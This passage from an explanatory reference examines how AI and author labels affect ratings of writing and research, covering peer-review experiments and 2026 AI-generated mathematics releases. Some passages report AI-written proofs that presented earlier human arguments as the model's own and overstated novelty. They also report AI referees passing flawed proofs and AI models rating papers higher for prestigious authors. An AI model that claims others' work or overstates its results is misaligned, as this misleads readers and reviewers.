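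The same study also shows the limits of the reply. The AI label cut the estimated effort by a factor of more than 20, but ratings hardly changed. If readers cared much about effort, we would expect a clear penalty even in a small sample. Raj and his co-authors found that readers judged a story just as harshly when a person had used AI as a tool as when the AI had written it alone, although the person presumably did some of the work.

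Valuing effort also can't explain lower ratings for qualities that don't depend on effort. A reader may enjoy a Cockney monologue less because GPT-4 wrote it, but that doesn't make the monologue a worse imitation of Cockney, or less coherent or logical. Readers seem to let a general preference for human work affect their answers to narrower questions. A reviewer who did this would lower a paper's soundness score because she admired the authors less. Her preference might be legitimate, but it wouldn't be evidence about the paper's soundness.

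The fiction studies therefore show that some people discount text labelled as AI-written even when they can judge its quality for themselves. We can't infer from them how much of the discount on AI-generated research comes from the same habit, because readers of an essay about a bus journey have no reason to worry about invented data.

### Abstracts and essays

Experiments on research writing are rarer, and most of them concern the prose rather than the findings. In *LLM or Human?*, machine-learning experts rated abstracts that a language model had edited higher than those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. They couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written, so this result doesn't rule out a dislike of AI. The experts were also rating different texts, so the edited abstracts may simply have been better.

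*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how a label affects the people who revise a text. The researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference. Each abstract was either the original from a published paper or GPT-4o's version of it, and only some editors learned which. Editors earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their version. The 159 reviewers compared the edited abstracts with the published ones without learning where the text they were judging had come from.

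| Abstract given to the editor | Source stated to the editor? | Average edit, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-generated | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

This design bears on the prediction that a label mainly affects effort, but it can't measure a reviewer's discount because the reviewers were blind. Editors changed slightly less of the AI-written abstracts when they knew the source, though the difference could be due to chance. Editors who doubted AI text should have changed more. Editors also changed less of the human-written abstracts when they knew the source, and that difference was statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to rewrite what they know is another person's work.

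The labelled AI abstracts had the highest acceptance rate, but the rise from 70.6% to 77.3% was not statistically significant at the usual level. Hazra and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the amount of editing. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because the editors of these abstracts edited less, and more editing went with a higher chance of acceptance. They may have made better changes. Either way, rewording an abstract is a poor proxy for checking a result.

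*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) often comes up in discussions of peer review, although its experiment didn't involve research. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Guanlin Li, 2026) cites it as evidence that disclosing AI help lowers ratings of "manuscript quality". In the experiment, 786 American crowd workers rated short essays and stories, such as an essay on whether it is easier to stay healthy now than in the past. Other crowd workers had written these alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or by revising a ChatGPT draft. About half of the raters learned which method the writer had used.

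Telling raters that ChatGPT had written the first draft significantly lowered their ratings of both essays and stories. On a scale of one to five stars, raters who were confident in their own writing rated essays 0.32 stars lower and stories 0.26 stars lower. Less confident raters rated essays 0.23 stars lower but did not rate stories significantly lower. Telling raters that ChatGPT had only edited the text lowered their ratings of stories but not of essays.

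If confident writers are better judges of an essay, they should have needed the label less, so this result is the opposite of what a rational discount predicts. But confidence is not the same as skill, and the two estimates for essays are too close to show a real difference. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for specific qualities, including organisation and grammar, which raters could judge from the text. This again suggests prejudice, or that raters' overall impression affected the narrower scores.

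The penalty on texts drafted by ChatGPT came mainly from raters who were less familiar with it, who took 0.39 stars off essays. Like the British result, this suggests that part of the discount comes from mistaken beliefs, which experience might correct. But people who like ChatGPT probably use it more, so their familiarity may be a result of their attitude rather than its cause.

The label also made raters disagree more about the same essay. If they had all relied less on the text and more on a shared estimate of how good AI essays are, their ratings should have moved closer together, so they apparently had different ideas about what the label meant. Disclosure therefore makes an author's result depend more on who reviews the work.

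In a comment, Guanlin Li recommends that reviewers treat disclosure as a sign of honesty and "not as a signal about research quality". Li examined policies from ten publishers and conferences and found that only Wiley's says that disclosed AI use is not grounds for rejection. The recommendation makes sense when AI has helped with the prose. But crowd workers' ratings of essays can't show that it is right for a claim based on unreleased data, where the reader has to rely on the source.

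### Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses

The largest set of expert ratings includes no comparison that could reveal a discount. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses from the background and central puzzle of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then invited the researchers who wrote those papers to rate the hypotheses. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

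The invitation asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas, and the main account of the study describes no group that rated the same ideas blind or under a human name. The ratings therefore can't show whether the scientists marked ideas down because AI generated them. They also can't show that AI ideas are worse than human ones. Blind ratings of ideas that researchers later carry out are better evidence on that question.

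This limits two of the paper's conclusions. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although seniority made no difference to the quality ratings. Bao and colleagues attribute this to dislike. They may be right, but senior scientists might be just as unwilling to adopt a junior colleague's idea, especially as respondents in general preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The finding is useful because it shows that willingness to adopt an idea can differ from belief that it is true.

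Bao and colleagues also say that social scientists' scepticism is justified, because AI ideas in their fields scored lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability. But the sceptics gave those scores themselves, knowing the source of the ideas. If the label lowered the scores, they can't justify the scepticism. An independent measure would require testing the hypotheses.

### The combination that these studies lack

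None of these experiments varies both the label and the reader's means of verifying the claim, though a study elsewhere may. They therefore don't directly test the central prediction, that a decisive check nearly removes the discount, or the prediction about releasing data, code or a formalised proof.

Comparing results across the studies can't establish whether checkability affects the discount, because the studies also differ in their labels, readers and questions. Readers discounted stories, which have no facts to check, but in one study they didn't discount policy messages, which have plenty. This could mean that checkability hardly matters, or it could be due to any of the other differences.

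A small change to the British survey would provide a first test. Half of the readers in each group could receive a link to official documents confirming the article's main figures, and would have to open it before rating accuracy. Assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a survey of about 4,700 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the link removed the discount entirely. That is not many more people than Wang and colleagues recruited. If the link only halved the discount, the survey would need about 19,000 people.

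## Field experiments with named and anonymous peer review

An author's name is a source label, and journals and conferences have tested for decades whether hiding it changes reviews. Studies of AI labels show how much a label changes ratings. Some of the experiments with human names also tracked the papers for years, so they can show whether reviewers who saw the names judged more accurately.

### Uchida's conference experiment

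Uchida ran her experiment in late 2019 at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. Reviewers score submissions from 1 to 10 after reading a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary, and never see the full paper. She randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see author names, and sent each of the 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not. The conference used all the scores in its real decisions.

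| Applicant | Average score, named reviewers | Average score, blind reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Reviewers who saw applicants' names scored students about half a point lower than other applicants, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Blinding cut that gap by over 60%, to 0.18 points, and cut the gap between institutions by about 30%, from 0.79 to 0.54. The change in the institution gap is less certain, with a p-value of 0.18 compared with 0.07 for students after Uchida corrected for testing several traits at once.

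Showing names widened the gap between senior applicants and students by 0.35 points, but the data don't establish how much of that was a premium for senior applicants and how much was a discount for students. Students' scores hardly changed while senior applicants' scores rose by 0.34 points, which suggests a premium and no discount. But reviewers who saw names may have been slightly more generous to everyone. A general rise of 0.17 points, plus a similar adjustment up for senior applicants and down for students, would produce the same averages.

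If the conference had used only named scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than other applicants to get in. With only blind scores, the difference would have been about one point. Switching from named to blind scores would have replaced 30% of the accepted papers, but Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 points to chance disagreement between reviewers.

### Whether names improved the forecasts

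Five years later, Uchida looked up each paper's citations and where it had appeared, if anywhere. About 71% of the papers had at least one citation and 55% had been published. Named and blind scores predicted citations equally well. With either, a paper that ranked 10 percentiles higher with reviewers ranked 2.6 percentiles higher in citations on average. For publication, weighted by the journal's impact, the figures were 1.8 percentiles for named scores and 2.2 for blind ones. Uchida could rule out that choosing papers by blind scores would have lowered citations by more than about five per paper, a tenth of a standard deviation.

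In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, the field study cited earlier, named and blind ratings also predicted eventual publication about equally well.

This result is hard to reconcile with the rational account. A two-page summary allows only a weak check, because a reviewer can't inspect the data, rerun the code or even read the full argument. Names should therefore have helped most here, but they didn't.

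One reply is that citations measure quality poorly. Random noise in citation counts would make both sets of scores look less accurate and might hide a small advantage for reviewers who saw the authors' names. But if citations are also biased, they probably favour well-known authors. Reviewers who saw names and favoured the same authors would then look better at forecasting than they were, so this bias can't explain why names gave no advantage.

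A better reply is that the groups of authors may differ too little for names to help reviewers. Papers from top-20 institutions averaged 33 citations and the rest averaged 20, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 54. Students' papers had slightly fewer citations than other applicants' but were slightly more likely to be published, and neither difference was statistically significant.

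A rough calculation from these figures shows that reviewers could have gained little from knowing an author's institution. Institution has a correlation of about 0.12 with later citations and about 0.17 with blind scores. If reviewers combined institution perfectly with their blind scores, the correlation between their scores and later citations would rise from 0.26 to about 0.27, a change far too small to detect with 657 papers. Misuse of names would be just as hard to detect, since adding a meaningless 0.35-point bonus to half the papers would lower the correlation by less than 0.01. Reviewers can learn more from a name than the rank of an institution, because they may know the author's earlier work, but Uchida's finding is compatible with reviewers having used names either well or badly.

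This reply is therefore a better defense of the theory than of the reviewers. If the groups hardly differ, a rational reviewer has little reason to score them differently, yet reviewers in the named condition did.

### How the model divides the gap

To find out why, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in late 2024. She asked reviewers to predict whether each paper would be online and published five years later, and how many citations it would have. For the papers they reviewed with names, she also asked the questions described earlier about the talk and the benefits of acceptance.

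Her model considers two submissions with the same content, one from a student and one from somebody more senior, and splits the difference in their named scores into four parts:

gap = accurate beliefs + inaccurate beliefs + other aims + residual

She holds content constant by comparing papers with similar blind scores, using each paper's second blind score to correct for noise in the first. She then measures how much papers with the same content actually differed in citations and publication, and how much reviewers expected them to differ. She uses the actual difference to estimate the part due to accurate beliefs, and the reviewers' error in predicting that difference to estimate the part due to inaccurate beliefs.

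The next step is to convert reviewers' beliefs into points on their scores. Scores were 0.64 points higher when reviewers were sure that a paper would be published than when they were sure it wouldn't. They were also 0.69 points higher for each extra point of expected talk quality on a five-point scale. Reviewers expected students' talks to be 0.31 points less engaging than other talks based on comparable submissions, so this belief lowered students' scores by about 0.21 points (0.31 × 0.69). The residual is whatever the listed beliefs and aims can't explain.

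| Source of the gap in named scores | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate beliefs about quality | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Inaccurate beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Residual | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

The totals differ slightly from the raw gaps because Uchida compares applicants who are alike in their other recorded traits and in subfield.

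Accurate beliefs about citations would have raised students' scores slightly, but the expected quality of the talk affected scores more. Reviewers expected students' papers to get about five fewer citations than comparable papers by others, when the real difference was about half a citation. This error may account for 0.13 points, but it was not statistically significant, and Uchida had to compare predictions made in 2024 with citations of papers from 2019.

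That expectation about talks may be wrong. Uchida treats choosing engaging talks as a separate aim because they are valuable whatever the quality of the paper. She couldn't test whether the expectation was accurate, since only accepted applicants give talks. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, neither ratings nor author characteristics predicted how good the talks were, how many questions they drew or how many people came. Reviewers in that study who saw authors' names also favoured first authors who were PhD students. If students' talks at Cosyne were as good as anyone else's, most of the student gap would come from inaccurate beliefs.

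For institutions, the residual is the largest part after content. Uchida describes it as consistent with animus or a preference for top-ranked places, which this reference calls blanket prejudice. But she can't rule out that the true residual is zero, and it would also include any legitimate aim she didn't ask about.

Her figures also show something close to screening off. Papers from lower-ranked institutions had 12 fewer citations than those from top-20 institutions, but only two fewer when they had the same noise-corrected blind score. Once an editor knows what blind readers generally think of a summary, the institution seems to add little information. The margin of error is about ten citations either way, so a useful difference could remain. Individual reviewers have only their own noisy scores, so they still have some reason to consider the institution. An editor could reduce the need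 for this by asking more people to read the paper.

### One paper under a famous or an unknown name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect using a single manuscript, a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Each reviewer saw a version that listed Smith, Inoua or nobody as corresponding author. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name can't have influenced their decision to take part.

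| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

The unknown name raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points, and the famous one lowered it by about 26. These reviewers had the full manuscript, so they should have relied less on the name than Cosyne's reviewers did.

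Part of this could still be rational. A Nobel laureate's papers may well be better than average, and a reviewer who can't settle whether an analysis is sound might reasonably trust him on the doubtful steps. But reviewers also rated the manuscript's organisation, figures and tables more highly under Smith's name, which is evidence against a purely rational explanation because they could see those for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare it to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of the others.

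The author's name affected reviewers with more citations just as much as those with fewer. We would expect a smaller effect on the more-cited reviewers if experience made them better at checking the paper, though a much-cited economist may not have had time to go through it carefully.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap was justified, because all the reviewers judged the same paper and no later outcome could be used to distinguish between their forecasts. It also used only one pair of names, and reviewers may have inferred nationality or ethnicity, as well as fame, from those names.

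Names also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name gave milder reviews than those who saw it only on the manuscript. Among these self-selected reviewers, his disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

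### Evidence from computer science conferences

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 submissions to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that accepted about one paper in six. As at Cosyne, most papers had two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Among papers with the same score from the blind reviewers, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review from a reviewer who saw the names by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58 and one from a top company by 2.10. A 30% chance of a favourable review would rise to 41% with a famous author and 47% with an author from a top company.

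These figures probably overstate the effect of names. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, so a reviewer who could see authors' names could choose a paper because she admired its author. Tomkins and colleagues warn in an earlier version of the study that this made the assignment of papers non-random. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the study's design and methods.

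The blind score is also an imperfect measure of quality. Two blind reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.38, which implies that the average of two scores has a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors write better papers, comparing papers with the same blind score removes only about 55% of the real difference in quality, and the other 45% looks like bias. Uchida's correction for noise avoids this problem.

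The bids are evidence about attention, which Bartoš and colleagues studied among landlords and employers. Reviewers who could see authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, while blind reviewers bid for 24.9. The first group's bids also slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. This fits the prediction that a selective evaluator spends less effort on sources she expects less of. Once reviewers had their papers, both groups wrote reviews of almost the same length.

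Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, examined a much larger set of human reviews, from over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference hides authors' names, but many authors had posted their papers online before reviewing began, so reviewers could find out who wrote them. Zhao and colleagues treated those papers as open, and papers with no public version before the decisions as blind. They sorted institutions into ten prestige tiers and gave each paper the average tier of its authors.

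From the lowest prestige tier to the highest, ratings rose by about 0.45 points on the ten-point scale for blind papers and 0.64 for open ones. The difference of 0.19 was statistically significant. When Zhao and colleagues measured prestige by the first author's institution alone, the difference was 0.06 and could have been due to chance. Prestigious authors therefore had most of their advantage even when reviewers had no preprint to find.

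Authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions, and they may post the papers they are proudest of, so Zhao and colleagues call the difference an upper bound on the effect of reputation. But many reviewers of "open" papers presumably never looked up who wrote them, which would make the effect of seeing a name seem smaller than it is. The difference could therefore overstate or understate that effect.

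They also found that reputation mattered most near the borderline for acceptance. This could happen even if reviewers don't rely more on names when they are undecided. Many papers have ratings close to the borderline, so a small uniform rise in ratings would carry more papers over it than over other points on the scale.

Zhao and colleagues then had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions with different descriptions of the author, keeping each manuscript the same. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when the author was described as little known. Averaged over the models, the increase was 0.39 points when they read only the abstract and 0.32 when they read the whole main text. Reading more text barely reduced the effect, though the models could not test its claims. The size of the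 effect is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report increases of both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same set-up. They think the simulation supports a causal interpretation of the human data, but the models may have biases that human reviewers lack.

Prestige doesn't always have a clear effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts attributed to authors from different countries and universities. They found only weak evidence that country or university affected the ratings, even though an abstract gives readers almost nothing to check. A Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger signal than a university's, which may partly explain the contrast with Huber and colleagues.

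### When a record reverses the gap

Unlike these studies, *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019) tested how the effect of a label changes as its bearer builds a record. The researchers posted on a mathematics forum where users rate one another's posts, using accounts with male or female names, some new and some with a history of good ratings. Users rated women's posts lower than men's when the accounts were new, but higher when the accounts had a history of good ratings.

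The reversal helps separate beliefs from tastes because readers interpret a record differently depending on why earlier raters were harsh. Suppose early raters expect men's posts to average 5 and women's 4, and give this expectation the same weight as how good the post looks, as in the formula for noisy signals. To get a 6, a man needs a post that looks like a 7 and a woman needs one that looks like an 8. A later reader then compares a man and a woman who both have a 6.

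If the later reader shares the early raters' expectations, she also estimates 6 for both posts, and the gap closes. Suppose instead that all raters, including her, expect 5 from everyone but take a point off women's posts out of dislike. She infers that the woman's post deserved a 7, then takes off her own point and gives it a 6. The woman's post doesn't end up with a higher score than the man's in either case. But if the later reader expects 5 from both and thinks the early raters expected too little of women, she estimates 6 for the man's post and 6.5 for the woman's.

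In this example the gap reverses because readers disagree about what to expect, and they can't all be right. Bohren and colleagues also conclude, from a fuller model, that biased beliefs caused the discrimination. That inference requires some assumption about tastes. A later reader who didn't share the early raters' dislike would put the woman at 7, so the gap could also reverse if prejudiced users rated mainly new accounts and fair-minded users rated mainly established ones.

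### What carries over to AI labels

The long follow-up is the most useful feature to copy in a study of AI labels, because an editor could randomly hide or show the label and then wait to see which papers held up. The experiments are also a reason not to assume that experts with the full manuscript will ignore the label. Inoua's result is the closest parallel, because reviewers knew little about him and the paper got lower ratings with his name on it than without it. None of the experiments varied whether reviewers could check the claims, so they can't show that a check would have removed the effect.

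The effect sizes probably don't carry over to AI-generated papers. Cosyne's student applicants produced papers about as good as everyone else's, while AI and human papers might differ a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the system and the field. A large difference would make the comparison with later outcomes much more informative. If half the papers came from an AI system and were a standard deviation worse on average, the label would correlate with quality at about 0.45, compared with 0.12 between institution and citations at Cosyne. Reviewers who saw the label and used it sensibly should then clearly outperform blind ones. If they didn't, that would be much stronger evidence against the rational account than there is now.

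Some reasons for favouring certain human authors also have no close equivalent for AI systems. An AI system has no career for a place on the conference programme to advance, and the quality of a talk is irrelevant to a journal article. A reviewer may still consider how acceptance would benefit the people who ran the system.

A record of verified results should help an AI system, just as good ratings helped the women on the forum, provided the record still applies to the system's current version.

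Who agrees to review could distort the results of a trial at a real journal. If the invitation says that an AI system wrote the paper, people who dislike such work may decline, and the remaining reviewers will show a smaller discount than reviewers in general would. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming an author in the invitation.

Citations would also be a worse outcome measure for AI papers than they were for Cosyne's. If scientists avoid citing work with an AI label, ratings from reviewers who saw the label will predict citations well even when those reviewers misjudged the work. A fair test needs outcomes that don't depend on what people think of the source, such as whether the code runs, the experiment replicates, or the proof passes a computer check.

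## The record in mathematics: AI proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematics can provide the kind of outcome needed for a fair test of labelled ratings, because a computer can check a formalised proof regardless of who wrote it. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written proofs, not all of which had been checked this way. Mathematicians had already faced a similar problem with human-written proofs that were too long to check.

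### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited 12 referees, who worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

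An AI label could still have mattered at that level of certainty. If an AI system had submitted the same proof with one-sixth of Hales's prior odds of being right, and the referees had learned just as much from their four years of work, they would have been about 94% certain.

Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%, so in 2003 he started a project to formalise the proof. The project finished in 2014, and he and 21 co-authors describe the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017).

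Experts can also accept a long human proof that has a gap. In the early 1980s, group theorists announced that they had classified all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, in a proof spread over thousands of journal pages. One part was incomplete until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a two-volume work.

### Transferable proofs

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps, without taking anything on the author's word.

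Some very strong evidence fails this standard. To test whether a large number is prime, a program can pick smaller numbers at random and do a short calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks will reveal that, so the chance that 20 random picks all miss it is less than one in a trillion. But a reader who sees the 20 picks in print has to trust that the author chose them at random and didn't search for 20 that all miss. She can avoid this by rerunning the test with her own random picks.

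Whether a proof is transferable in practice also depends on the reader. If no expert can follow it, its steps can't convince anyone. A formalised proof lets the reader trust the checker instead of the author. This isn't quite the transferability Easwaran described, because the reader doesn't consider each step herself, but it serves the same purpose.

### Ten results with Lean proofs

OpenAI's three big mathematical releases of 2026 differed in how much of the work a computer could check.

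| Release | Lean proofs | Main complaints | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: ten results, 249 pages | All ten | Missing credit, exaggerated novelty | An audit found none confirmed in a main result |
| September: Navier–Stokes, 166 pages | Yes | Credit, conduct, unreadable text | Few mathematicians thought it wrong |
| October: 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Volume, uneven writing, unverified proofs | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within about a day |

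The August results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the repository's reported "sorry" count was zero. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't supplied, so a count of zero means no step is missing.

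Even readers who couldn't follow the mathematics could discuss this guarantee. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) says its writers are not qualified to judge the results but can comment on how OpenAI guaranteed them.

The experts' complaints were about credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which the model had presented as its own. Another result established that some groups are not sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups cannot approximate them. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge at first. After reading the proof as he would have read a person's work, he and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers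 published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it later corrected the wording.

Neither mathematician is reported to have said the theorems were false. Their reaction fits a rational discount. A decisive check should remove nearly all of the discount on correctness, but the discount on novelty and credit can remain.

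Human readers also made mistakes when they checked these proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers 18 documents on individual chapters and finds no confirmed substantive error in a main result. An early critic thought that a lemma about quantum games had a condition reversed, but the critic was working from an altered version of the manuscript's formula, which concerned the probability of failing a game. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and was withdrawn after the typeset page was checked. A reviewer of another chapter could not regard the analysis as fully checked.

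A reader who finds an apparent counterexample to a machine-checked lemma should therefore first confirm that it applies to the exact formula the computer checked.

### The Navier–Stokes claim before and after publication

On 8 September OpenAI told reporters that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. The problem asks whether, under the standard equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and OpenAI said that it can.

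OpenAI hadn't published its claimed proof when Stan (2026) reported the announcement in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, so the claim was then about as checkable as the hospital finding. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had meanwhile posted proofs about related equations with Lean files that anyone could check. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach OpenAI's model used, told Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us."

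OpenAI then released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out, readers no longer had to take the company's word for the mathematics. They could also see exactly what the company claimed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. That is enough to settle the prize problem, but it doesn't show that smooth solutions can break down without such a force.

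Two weeks later, mathematicians generally believed the proof, although few had understood it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. He also said that the paper "doesn't teach us much". Quanta Magazine attributed mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check.

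The mathematicians believed the result while many of them were angry with OpenAI. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's approach, which the company denied. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement deploring the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. If dislike of the source were enough to make mathematicians doubt a result, we would expect them to have doubted this one. This is the best evidence in the mathematical record against a blanket prejudice about whether AI proofs are correct, though it comes from a few interviews about one famous theorem.

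The check also took surprisingly little time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, started from an old rule of thumb that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives

166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

OpenAI reported that formalising and verifying the proof took 17 hours, while Hales's team needed 11 years. The 17 hours can't be compared directly with the factor of 20, because the first is elapsed time for a computer system and the second is a guess.

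If formalisation becomes this easy, the lack of a Lean proof will count against a claim more than it did in 2005, when almost no mathematician could have written one.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The share of published results that are true therefore depends on both the model and OpenAI's selection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted the company to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

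According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems ranging from flawed proofs and incorrect statements to an obsolete citation.

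News reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true if someone outside the company spotted the sign error while its staff were finding the faults in the other 14, but the public accounts don't settle it. If outsiders found the sign error, expert readers can catch some errors very quickly, whereas if OpenAI found it, the company published before it had finished checking.

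The reports also differ on how much OpenAI had verified. Infobae, citing the repository, says that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, which implies that about 58% did not. Fakti reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results were released without full verification. The figures may differ because the representative was counting manuscripts instead of main results, or accepted another kind of check as full verification. The 42% figure is more useful here because it refers to a specific kind of check.

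To work out how much a missing Lean proof should lower a reader's confidence, suppose that 5 out of every 100 main results are false, and that OpenAI can't produce a Lean proof for a false one. All 5 would then be among the 58 results without Lean proofs, so about 9% of those would be false. A reader who knows only that a result came from this release should be 95% sure that it's true. She should be 91% sure if she learns that it has no Lean proof, and almost certain if she learns that it has one.

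The true error rate is unknown. Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but that counts only errors somebody noticed on the first day. One specialist spending two weeks on each manuscript would need about 28 years to read them all. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that proofs may start to arrive faster than people can review them.

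A good test of the argument is whether the errors were all in results without Lean proofs, but public reports don't establish this. The three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no Lean proofs of their theorems, because otherwise OpenAI could have repaired the text and kept the results. The 14 revisions are less informative, since a manuscript may need rewriting even if its theorem has a valid Lean proof.

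Infobae, citing The Conversation, reports that OpenAI later corrected further manuscripts for faults that invalidated their conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a test of OSVerify, an AI refereeing tool, on eleven OpenAI preprints. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. None of the four problems that *Notes* names is among August's ten, and it is unclear how many of the eleven preprints had Lean proofs. The result is still a reason not to treat "contains an error" as equivalent to "is false". A reviewer could reasonably give these papers a low score for soundness and still think that their theorems are probably true.

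### AI referees

Authors without a Lean proof can ask other AI systems to review their work. This takes much less effort than finding a human expert, but the AI reviewers may pass a large share of flawed work. *Notes* describes a manuscript by Q. Tang about a 2022 conjecture in geometry and algebra. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

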